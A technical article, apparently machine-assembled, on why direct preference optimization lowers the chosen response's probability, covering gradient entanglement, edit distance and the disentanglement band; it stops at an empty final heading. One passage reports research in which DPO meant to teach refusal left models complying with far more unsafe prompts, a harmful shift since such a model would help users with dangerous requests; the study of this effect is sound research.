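# Similarity between chosen and rejected responses as a cause of falling chosen-response probability in direct preference optimization

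## DPO and the fall of the chosen response's probability

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. The response that a person or another model marked as better is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate reward model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to openly reproduce the older procedure when DPO appeared, and that models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 set off a wave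 of research on DPO later that year.

Oddly, DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. One of the most common explanations is that the fall is worst when the two responses in a pair are nearly alike.

### Log-probability and the reference model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm, the log-probability, is a sum:

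$$\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\ln \pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the response $y$, and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.3. Longer responses have far lower probabilities. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives log-probabilities of −46.8 and −47.4 under Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the two responses in one pair, so the likelier response has a probability of about $5\times10^{-21}$. A drop of one unit in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7.

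DPO also needs a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed during training. It is normally a copy of the model from just before DPO begins. By then the model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example responses.

### A loss that depends only on the margin

Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The DPO loss is

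$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to the reference model. Each log-ratio compares a response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model.

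Rearranging the terms makes the loss easier to read. Let the margin $m_\theta$ be the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one, and let $m_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model. The loss for one pair is then $-\ln\sigma(\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}))$. Since $m_{\text{ref}}$ never changes, training can lower the loss only by widening the margin, and any way of widening it will do. With $\beta=0.1$:

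| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.69 |
| After, both fall | −50 | −72 | 22 | 0.13 |
| After, chosen rises | −30 | −52 | 22 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the chosen response's probability has fallen by a factor of about 22,000, yet the loss is the same as in the third row.

This insensitivity comes from the step that makes DPO practical to compute. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). They then write the reward of a response as $\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses to the prompt and takes a great deal of computation to estimate. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels $Z(x)$, along with any shift common to the two log-ratios.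 The paper's intuition that a training step raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's holds for each half of the step alone. But both halves change the same parameters, and the gradient inner product measures how far one undoes the other.

*C2-DPO* (2025) ties DPO to an alternative optimization problem and proves that both responses tend to lose probability under that problem's optimal policy. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a wider family of losses. It shows that the DPO loss also fits a problem in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only the responses in the dataset. In any optimal solution to that problem, both responses of a pair end with at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of their reference probability, provided that some response outside the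 dataset would earn at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet, because the dataset has only two responses per prompt and there are practically endless others. The proof concerns optimal solutions, not the path training takes towards them. It makes no assumption about how similar the two responses are, so similarity cannot be the whole reason why a fall is possible, though it might explain which pairs fall and how far.

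### Likelihood displacement, benign and catastrophic

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the effect the name likelihood displacement and a definition. Suppose that training has reduced the loss, taking the parameters from $\theta_{\text{init}}$ to $\theta_{\text{fin}}$. Displacement has occurred for a single pair if

$$\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

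and for a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if the same holds on average:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\ln\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

Neither condition involves the rejected response. The chosen response can meet them without becoming less probable than the rejected one, and in many cases it remains much more probable. Because the second condition concerns an average, a minority of pairs with steep falls can satisfy it while most chosen responses gain probability. Similarly, a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so steep falls in a few tokens can lower it even if most tokens gain. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks the change token by token and attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens that drop sharply.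 The effect also extends beyond the training pairs. On test data, *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both shift clearly downwards after DPO.

Probabilities over all responses add up to one, so other responses gain any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose in total. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms by experiment that the lost probability moves to responses outside the training data. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

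Their simplest experiment, on models from 2024 and earlier, produced both kinds. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to reply with a single token whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT on the chosen tokens, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and averaged the largest drop in the chosen token's probability:

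| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable gains, same meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variant of No | Yes and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes | |
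| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The variants differ only in a capital letter or a leading space, so training a model to say No instead of Never could make it more likely to say Yes. All the catastrophic cases in the table come from pairs with similar meanings, but the size of the fall doesn't follow this pattern. The largest fall, in Llama-3-8B, is for Yes and No, which are opposites. At least for these few tokens, similarity in meaning seems to affect where the probability goes more than how much the chosen response loses.

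The second experiment was closer to real use. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose the preferred one. DPO on these pairs was meant only to teach refusal, but the share of training prompts that the models refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

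Displacement does not usually cause such catastrophes. DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. It may even help with open-ended tasks, since *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) cites findings that preventing displacement makes models worse at them, though it improves factual accuracy. A fall in the chosen response's probability therefore does not by itself show that training has failed.

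### The similarity claim and its early rivals

Two papers from early 2024 informally attributed the fall to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) points to pairs with a small edit distance, which is the least number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared two training runs. When they trained Pythia-1.4B on the AlpacaFarm dataset, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected response fell. They explained the difference by saying that UltraFeedback's responses are more distinct in meaning, since the dataset often pairs a response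 from a stronger model, such as GPT-4, with one from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5.

This is weak evidence that similarity causes the chosen response's probability to fall. The two runs also differed in model size, model family and prior training, any of which could have produced the contrast. Tajwar and colleagues named similarity as one factor among several.

Another of their factors was limited model capacity, because a small model may be unable to raise the probability of one response while lowering that of the other. A third was the number of training samples. In a toy problem, training raised the probability of the chosen responses when there were few prompts for the size of the model, but with more prompts, it began to fall along with that of the rejected responses.

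The remaining rival explanation attributed the fall to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that precedes DPO. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) starts from the identity that the average log-ratio of responses sampled from the reference model is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. The divergence is positive once the model has moved, so responses typical of the reference model must lose log-probability on average. If SFT has taught the reference model to produce exactly the chosen responses, then their log-probability must fall. In the paper's experiments with Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, the probability of the chosen responses did fall when SFT came first, and it stayed above its starting level without SFT. Tajwar and colleagues objected that the argument requires the reference model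 to match the distribution of the chosen responses exactly. Ordinary training does not achieve this, and the chosen response's probability often falls anyway.

The single-token experiments showed that displacement needs none of these conditions. An 8-billion-parameter model surely has enough capacity to learn one token for one prompt, there was only one training sample, and Razin and colleagues found similar falls when they started from base models without the SFT phase. These conditions can still make displacement worse. For example, extra training samples can deepen the fall for a given pair even when their own preferences are unrelated to it. But showing that the other conditions are unnecessary does not establish similarity as the cause. In 2026, Pipano and colleagues still described the theoretical understanding as partial.

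### Three meanings of "similar"

Part of the difficulty is that "similarity" has more than one meaning. *DPO-Shift* refers to semantic similarity and cites Tajwar, Pal and Razin together for it, but Chen and colleagues point out that these works measured similarity with different metrics. It is useful to distinguish three meanings.

Two responses can have many tokens in common. Edit distance measures this similarity and can be computed from the text without a model. For example, a worked solution and a copy of it with one digit changed have a small edit distance.

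Chosen and rejected responses can also produce similar internal representations. At each position in a response, the model computes a hidden embedding, a vector it uses to predict the next token. Two responses are similar in this sense when their vectors point in similar directions, which depends on the model as well as the text. Razin and colleagues based their own measure, the CHES score, on these vectors.

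Finally, the responses can be nearly equal in likelihood or in quality. Chen and colleagues select pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by no more than 3, which means that neither response is more than about 20 times as probable as the other. The pair with −46.8 and −47.4 would qualify, since its difference is only 0.6. They call such pairs noisy, without implying that the labels are wrong, and concede that the gap in likelihood seems an imperfect proxy for how ambiguous a pair is. Near-equality in quality depends on the judgment of whoever compares the responses, and a judge may find it hard to choose between two texts to which a model assigns very different probabilities.

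A pair can be similar in one of these senses and not in another. The worked solution and its altered copy share almost every token, but if the changed digit makes the sum wrong, a capable model may assign one a much higher probability than the other. A short answer in unusual words and a long one in predictable words can have the same log-probability while sharing almost no phrases. Two refusals, such as "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this request is unsafe", can differ in nearly every word and still be the same kind of answer.

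## How one training step ties the two responses together

A DPO step tries to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. These two effects interfere because both responses depend on the same parameters. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) named this interference gradient entanglement and worked out its size.

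### From the loss to a single step

The gradient of a log-probability is a vector with one entry per model parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Write $g^+$ for the gradient of $\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ and $g^-$ for the gradient of $\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$. The margin then has the gradient $g^+-g^-$, and since the loss depends only on the margin, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

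$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

For a small step, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$, which is the sum of the products of their entries. This first-order approximation gives

$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right)$$

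$$\Delta\ln\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\lVert g\rVert$ is the norm (length) of a gradient, and $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is the gradient inner product. The chosen response gains $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ from the push that favours it and loses $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ from the push against the rejected response. If the inner product were zero, neither push would affect the other response, but it is usually positive for two responses to the same prompt.

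The factor $C$ is always positive, so it affects the size of both changes but never their direction. At the start of training, the margin equals its reference value and the $\sigma$ in $C$ is 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, $\sigma$ falls to 0.12 once the margin has grown by 20. DPO therefore makes smaller updates on pairs that the model has already learned to separate. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that the strongest updates go to pairs that the model ranks worse than the reference model does, and they suggest that similar pairs may be among these. If so, similar pairs would change faster.

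### The three possible outcomes

Subtracting the second change from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative. The chosen response therefore cannot fall while the rejected one rises. Apart from borderline cases where one of them stays still, three outcomes remain:

| Chosen | Rejected | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| rises | falls | $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is smaller than both $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ and $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ |
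| falls | falls | $\lVert g^+\rVert^2<\langle g^+,g^-\rangle<\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ |
| rises | rises | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2<\langle g^+,g^-\rangle<\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ |

It helps to separate the direction of the gradients from their size. Their cosine, $\rho=\langle g^+,g^-\rangle/(\lVert g^+\rVert\lVert g^-\rVert)$, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The chosen response falls exactly when

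$$\rho>\frac{\lVert g^+\rVert}{\lVert g^-\rVert}$$

Suppose that the chosen gradient has norm 2 and the rejected gradient has norm 3. The threshold is then a cosine of 2/3. The table shows one step at three different cosines, with the changes in multiples of $C$:

| Cosine | Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Chosen, per unit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 | +0.14 |
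| 0.8 | 4.8 | −0.8 | −4.2 | +3.4 | −0.24 |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | −1.7 | −3.3 | +1.6 | −1.06 |

As the cosine rises, each training step widens the margin less and adds less to the chosen log-probability, which eventually starts to fall. If these rates held throughout training, widening the margin by 20 would raise the chosen log-probability by about 3 at a cosine of 0.5. The same widening would lower it by about 5 at a cosine of 0.8 and by about 21 at 0.95, and a drop of 21 divides the probability by more than a billion.

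### Similarity needs a larger rejected gradient

The example depends on the rejected gradient being larger. Similarity in direction amplifies the effect of a difference in norm, whichever gradient is larger. If both gradients have the same norm $\lVert g\rVert$, the chosen log-probability changes by $C\lVert g\rVert^2(1-\rho)$, which cannot be negative. Half of any increase in the margin then comes from a rise in the chosen log-probability and half from a fall in the rejected one, however similar the two responses are. If the norms in the example are swapped, both log-probabilities rise at a cosine of 0.95, the chosen one by 3.3 and the rejected one by 1.7.

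Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often larger than the chosen one in practice. One likely reason is that improbable tokens have large gradients. For a model choosing between two tokens, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the two scores has norm $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The norm is 0.14 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.27 for one with probability 0.1. DPO usually lowers the probability of the rejected response more than that of the chosen one, so the imbalance may widen during training. Houliston and colleagues similarly warn that rejected responses with low probability can keep falling throughout training. Each extra token also adds its own gradient to the sum, so a rejected response much longer than the chosen one will tend to have the larger total.

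The more closely the two gradients align, the less the rejected gradient has to exceed the chosen one in size before the chosen response's probability falls. It has to be 25% larger at a cosine similarity of 0.8, but only about 1% larger at 0.99.

### Counting the damage per unit of margin

Two identical responses have identical gradients, so $g^+-g^-$ is zero and the step changes nothing. Near-identical pairs come close to this limit. Let $\delta=g^--g^+$. The step changes the chosen log-probability by $-C\langle g^+,\delta\rangle$ and the margin by $C\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Halving $\delta$ without changing its direction halves the change in the chosen log-probability but quarters the gain in margin, so any fall in the chosen log-probability is twice as large per unit of margin gained.

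If the chosen and rejected gradients have norms of 2 and 2.1 and a cosine of 0.99, one step lowers the chosen log-probability by $0.16C$, about a tenth of the fall in the last row of the table. But the margin grows by only $0.09C$, so the chosen log-probability falls by about 1.7 per unit of margin gained, compared with 1.06 in that row.

The most similar pairs lower the chosen response's probability very little per step, but only because the model learns almost nothing from them. The loss depends only on the margin, so the drop per unit of margin is a better measure of the effect of learning a preference. The total drop also depends on how much margin the pair gains. DPO usually runs for a fixed number of passes through the data, and training may end before a near-identical pair has gained much. However, $C$ stays near its starting value for such a pair, so DPO keeps pushing its margin up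 after easing off on other pairs.

### The summarization runs

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues looked for these joint movements while training Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They trained each model for one epoch, with $\beta=0.1$ and no SFT beforehand, and tracked the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs. The margin grew in both models, and the two log-probabilities moved up and down together. Both trended downward in Llama-3 but upward overall in Mistral, where the rise was clearest near the end of training. When comparing loss functions, however, Yuan and colleagues describe DPO as tending to lower both.

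The opposite trends in the two models are hard to explain from the text alone, because both models trained on the same pairs of summaries, with the same edit distances. The cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients was also similar in both, at roughly 0.8 to 0.9. At a cosine of 0.9, the chosen response's probability falls if the rejected gradient is more than about 11% larger than the chosen gradient, and at 0.8 the threshold is 25%. A modest difference in gradient sizes could therefore account for the opposite trends.

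The runs also included eight other losses, and the gradient cosines were again roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The chosen log-probability rose under the four losses with an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability of the chosen response. It also rose under SPPO, which treats the two responses separately, while the rejected log-probability fell. Both fell under R-DPO, which adds only a length correction to DPO. Whether the chosen log-probability rose or fell thus varied with the loss, even though the similarity of the gradients hardly changed.

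These runs test the three conditions only indirectly. A step on one pair changes the log-probability of any other response, with gradient $g'$, by about $C\langle g',g^+-g^-\rangle$. The curves for held-out pairs add up thousands of these changes, whereas the conditions describe how a step on one pair affects that same pair. Training software also commonly uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter separately. The norms and inner products in the equations must then be rescaled to match, and gradients with equal norms may have unequal norms after rescaling.

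In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, using responses that differed in one word. The chosen response's probability fell even in runs where the inner product did not violate the condition for it to rise. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The direction of the error fits a simple model in which training changes only the final layer. Each log-probability is then a concave function of the parameters, meaning that it curves downwards, so the first-order estimate is an upper bound. After a step of realistic size, the log-probability is always a little lower than the equations predict. The rule that equal gradients keep the chosen response's probability from falling is therefore safe only for small steps.

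### The disentanglement band

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, but a loss need not do so. A more general step is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(d^+g^+-d^-g^-)$$

where the loss determines the positive weights $d^+$ and $d^-$. Yuan and colleagues had already extended their conditions to such weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, turned them into a single range for the ratio of the weights. If the cosine is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise, at first order, exactly when

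$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}\;\le\;\frac{d^+}{d^-}\;\le\;\frac1\rho\,\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely below the band and more likely above it. On a logarithmic scale, the band is centred on the ratio of the gradient norms and has a width of $2\lvert\ln\rho\rvert$, which shrinks to zero as the cosine $\rho$ approaches 1.

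With gradient norms of 2 and 3, the band runs from 0.75 to 3 at a cosine of 0.5, from 1.2 to 1.88 at 0.8, and from 1.43 to 1.58 at 0.95. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is inside the band at a cosine of 0.5 but below it at the other two. A loss with a ratio of 1.5 would be inside all three bands, but at a cosine of 0.95 the ratio could vary by only about 5% before leaving the band. So the more similar the gradients are, the more precisely the weights set by the loss must match them.

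An SFT term can raise the ratio $d^+/d^-$ too far. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) adds an SFT term to a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, an SFT weight of 1 and a margin of zero, $d^+$ is 1.05 and $d^-$ is 0.05. The ratio is then 21, far above any of the three bands, and the probabilities of both responses rise.

DIL-BCE, a loss derived from imitation learning, separately adjusts the weight on the chosen response, $d^+$, and the weight on the rejected response, $d^-$. Both start at 0.5, as in a DPO step with equal weights. Once both log-probabilities have fallen by 2, $d^+$ is 0.88 and $d^-$ is 0.12, so the loss pushes the chosen response up about seven times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. DPO doesn't make this correction, because a fall common to both responses leaves its margin unchanged. This fits the finding by Chen, Wu and colleagues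 that training often enters the band only after an initial phase outside it.

### Testing the band

Chen, Wu and colleagues trained four models, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly on the UltraFeedback dataset. During training, they recorded the ratio of the weights, the edges of the band and the log-probabilities of the two responses. To save computation, they estimated the gradients from the output layer, or from the last trainable layers when most of the model was frozen. In a check on Mistral-7B, the estimated band had a similar width and trend to the band computed from all trainable parameters.

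On the two Pythia models, DPO repeatedly dropped below the band, and the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability. The falls were more pronounced in the larger model. CPO often reached or crossed the upper edge, and both responses gained probability, even though its gradients had a low cosine and hence a wide band. DDRO, another loss with separate weights, left the band on Pythia-2.8B and did not produce the desired pattern, so separate weights do not guarantee that pattern either.

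Some of this agreement follows from the mathematics, because being inside the band and having the desired pattern are equivalent to first order. The runs are still a useful check that the approximation holds with AdamW, batches of 32 pairs and gradients estimated from part of the model. Chen, Wu and colleagues did not vary how alike the responses were, so the runs provide only observational evidence about similarity.

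Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients at each step so that the ratio of their weights, $d^+/d^-$, moves to the centre of the band, $\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$. Yuan and colleagues had proposed the same ratio for a normalized version of DPO. In the example with a cosine of 0.95, exact calibration would change the chosen response's movement from $-1.7C$ to about $+0.24C$, but the margin would grow by $0.61C$ per step instead of $1.6C$.

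In the experiments, calibration kept the ratio inside the band for more of the training, and the chosen response's probability more often held steady while the rejected response's fell. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO alone gradually lowered the chosen response's probability, calibration made the curves more stable. Mistral-7B still had short stretches under calibrated CPO in which both probabilities fell. Calibration brought these improvements without changing the preference pairs, which is good evidence that the balance of the weights affects whether similar gradients lower the chosen response's probability.

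The effect on the models' abilities is less clear. Calibration raised the average score of DPO-trained Mistral-7B on six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, but the uncalibrated run had fallen to roughly random guessing on two multiple-choice tests. When Chen, Wu and colleagues trained for two epochs instead of one, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. On Qwen2.5-7B the average rose from 44.80 to 45.28, a small gain given standard errors of up to three points on individual benchmarks.

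## Small edits and shared tokens

The cosine between the two gradients measures how tightly a pair is coupled, but computing it takes a pass through the model for each response, which is much more work than comparing the two texts. If shared tokens align the gradients, then counting the differences between two responses should show which pairs are at risk of lowering the chosen response's probability.

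### Edit distance

For preference pairs, edit distance counts edits to tokens rather than letters, as in *DCRM* (2025), a measure of how useful a pair is for training. Take these two responses, counting each word as one token:

- It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement
- It has a negative sentiment based on my judgement

One substitution turns the first response into the second, so their edit distance is 1. A single edit changes a larger share of a two-token response than of a two-hundred-token one, so the normalized edit distance divides by the length of the longer response. The result ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing aligned). Here it is 1/9, or about 0.11.

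The measure does not account for meaning. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" state the same fact, but they have an edit distance of 4 and a normalized distance of 0.67, ignoring capitalization. The measure also does not account for where the edits occur. Changing the first word counts as one edit, as does changing the last, but DPO can have very different effects in the two cases.

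### The claim of Pal and colleagues

According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues found in *Smaug* that the chosen log-probability drops during DPO on datasets whose pairs differ by only a few edits. Pal and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DPO-Positive, which penalizes the model whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) used DPO-Positive for a Polish language model and describe the method as most helpful for pairs with small edit distances. In the loss they give, with $\beta=0.05$ and a penalty strength of 2.5, a chosen response below its reference probability gets 51 times the weight of the rejected one.

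Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) still repeat this claim in *GAW-PO*, writing that the chosen response can lose probability "in particular when the two responses differ in only a few tokens", and citing Razin and colleagues among others. But Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict the fall on ordinary preference data. They also point out that the earlier theory covered only simple settings, such as linear models and responses that differ by one token. The one-token case is still useful because it shows exactly which tokens lose probability and why.

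### One changed token in the middle

Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses of equal length that differ at a single position. Before it comes a shared prefix and after it a shared suffix. Their Theorem 3 gives the effect of one small DPO step on each token of the chosen response, leaving out the constant factor $C$:

| Position | Change in the chosen token's log-probability | Direction |
|---|---|---|
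| Shared prefix | 0 | none |
| Differing token | $1-p_c+p_r$ | rises |
| Shared suffix | $(1-p_*)(q_*-p_*)-\sum_{j\neq *}p_j(q_j-p_j)$ | falls |

$p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens at the position where the two responses differ. At a suffix position, $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ after the chosen token, and $q_j$ is its probability after the rejected token. The star marks the token that both responses contain at that suffix position.

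All three results follow from how a gradient step changes the scores (logits) from which a model computes its probabilities. A step that increases a token's log-probability raises that token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that other token's own probability. DPO makes this change for the tokens of the chosen response and the opposite change for those of the rejected one.

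In the prefix, both responses have the same tokens in the same context. The two pushes are equal and opposite, and they cancel.

Both responses have the same context at the position where they differ, so the model's token probabilities there are the same for both. Subtracting the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability from that of the chosen token's leaves +1 on the chosen token's score, −1 on the rejected token's score and 0 on all others. The +1 raises the chosen token's log-probability by $1-p_c$, and the −1 raises it by $p_r$ because it lowers the score of a competing token, for a total increase of $1-p_c+p_r$.

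Yuan and colleagues have this expression in their appendix, but the theorem in their main text has the signs reversed, as $1+p_c-p_r$. Neither expression can be negative, so the error affects the size of the chosen token's change but not its direction. With probabilities of 0.6 for the chosen token and 0.3 for the rejected one, the chosen token gains 0.7, whereas the reversed formula gives 1.3, which is the amount that the rejected token loses.

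### Why the suffix loses

Once the responses have diverged, they contain the same tokens in different contexts. Suppose that the vocabulary has only two tokens, and that the model gives the next shared token a probability of 0.9 after the chosen token and 0.7 after the rejected one. The chosen push raises the shared token's score by 0.1, because the model already expects the token there. The rejected push lowers it by 0.3, because the model was less sure of it. The net effect is −0.2 on this token's score and +0.2 on the other's. In the chosen response, the shared token's log-probability changes by

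$$0.1\times(-0.2)-0.1\times0.2=-0.04$$

The same token loses 0.12 in the rejected response, so the margin grows by 0.08. The loss falls even though both responses have become less probable at this position. This is the simplest case of a larger rejected gradient, since the two gradients point in exactly the same direction and the rejected one is three times as long.

One suffix token costs the chosen response little, but the costs add up. If every suffix token has these same probabilities, one step has the following effects:

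| Suffix tokens | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.70 | −1.30 | +2.00 |
| 10 | +0.30 | −2.50 | +2.80 |
| 18 | −0.02 | −3.46 | +3.44 |
| 50 | −1.30 | −7.30 | +6.00 |

Eighteen suffix tokens are enough to outweigh the gain at the differing token. With the reversed sign, it would take 33. The edit distance is 1 in every row, so it alone does not determine whether the chosen response's probability rises or falls. The normalized distance shrinks as the suffix grows, but it would shrink just as much if the extra tokens came before the difference, where they have no effect in this analysis.

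The table describes a single step, and further steps shift the balance towards the suffix. A token that starts with a probability of 0.6 can gain at most 0.51 in log-probability during training, because its probability cannot exceed 1, while losses in the suffix have no such limit. The token's gain per step also shrinks as its probability rises. When the chosen token has a probability of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.05, the gain is only 0.15, which the losses on four of the suffix tokens above would cancel. A suffix too short to lower the chosen response's probability at the start of training may therefore lower it later.

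### When the assumption fails

The shared suffix loses probability only under an assumption that Yuan and colleagues take from Pal and colleagues. Each token in the suffix must be at least as probable after the chosen token as after the rejected one, and every alternative token at that position must be at most as probable.

This is plausible when the chosen response is a natural text and the rejected response is a copy with an error inserted, such as a worked solution with one wrong number. The text after the error was written to follow the original, so the model should assign it a slightly lower probability in the rejected response.

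The reverse can happen when the rejected response was written first. Suppose a model writes a solution with a mistake, and an editor corrects the wrong number but leaves the later lines, which still use it. The shared suffix then fits the rejected response better. Swapping the probabilities in the earlier example, to 0.7 after the chosen token and 0.9 after the rejected one, turns the loss of 0.04 into a gain of 0.12. The rejected response's suffix also gains, by 0.04 per token. If the differing token doesn't affect what follows, the two probabilities are equal and the suffix's probability doesn't change.

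With a realistic vocabulary, the second half of the assumption matters too. Suppose that after the chosen token, the model assigns probability 0.5 to the shared token and 0.5 to a competitor. After the rejected token, it assigns 0.4 to the shared token, 0 to that competitor and 0.6 to a third token. The shared token is more probable after the chosen token, as the assumption requires, yet its log-probability in the chosen response rises by 0.2 because the step lowers the shared token's score slightly and the competitor's much more.

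The proof also assumes that the two responses share the same parameters at each position after they diverge. The scores there belong to two different contexts, but the proof applies the combined push to both. If the two contexts had entirely separate parameters, only the chosen push would reach the chosen response, and each suffix token in the example would gain 0.02. A real model lies somewhere between these extremes. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the rejected push carries over to the chosen context, the change is $0.02-0.06\kappa$, which is negative once $\kappa$ exceeds one third. Shared tokens therefore lower the chosen response's probability only if the model processes the two contexts similarly enough for a change in one to carry over to the other.

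### A change at the last token

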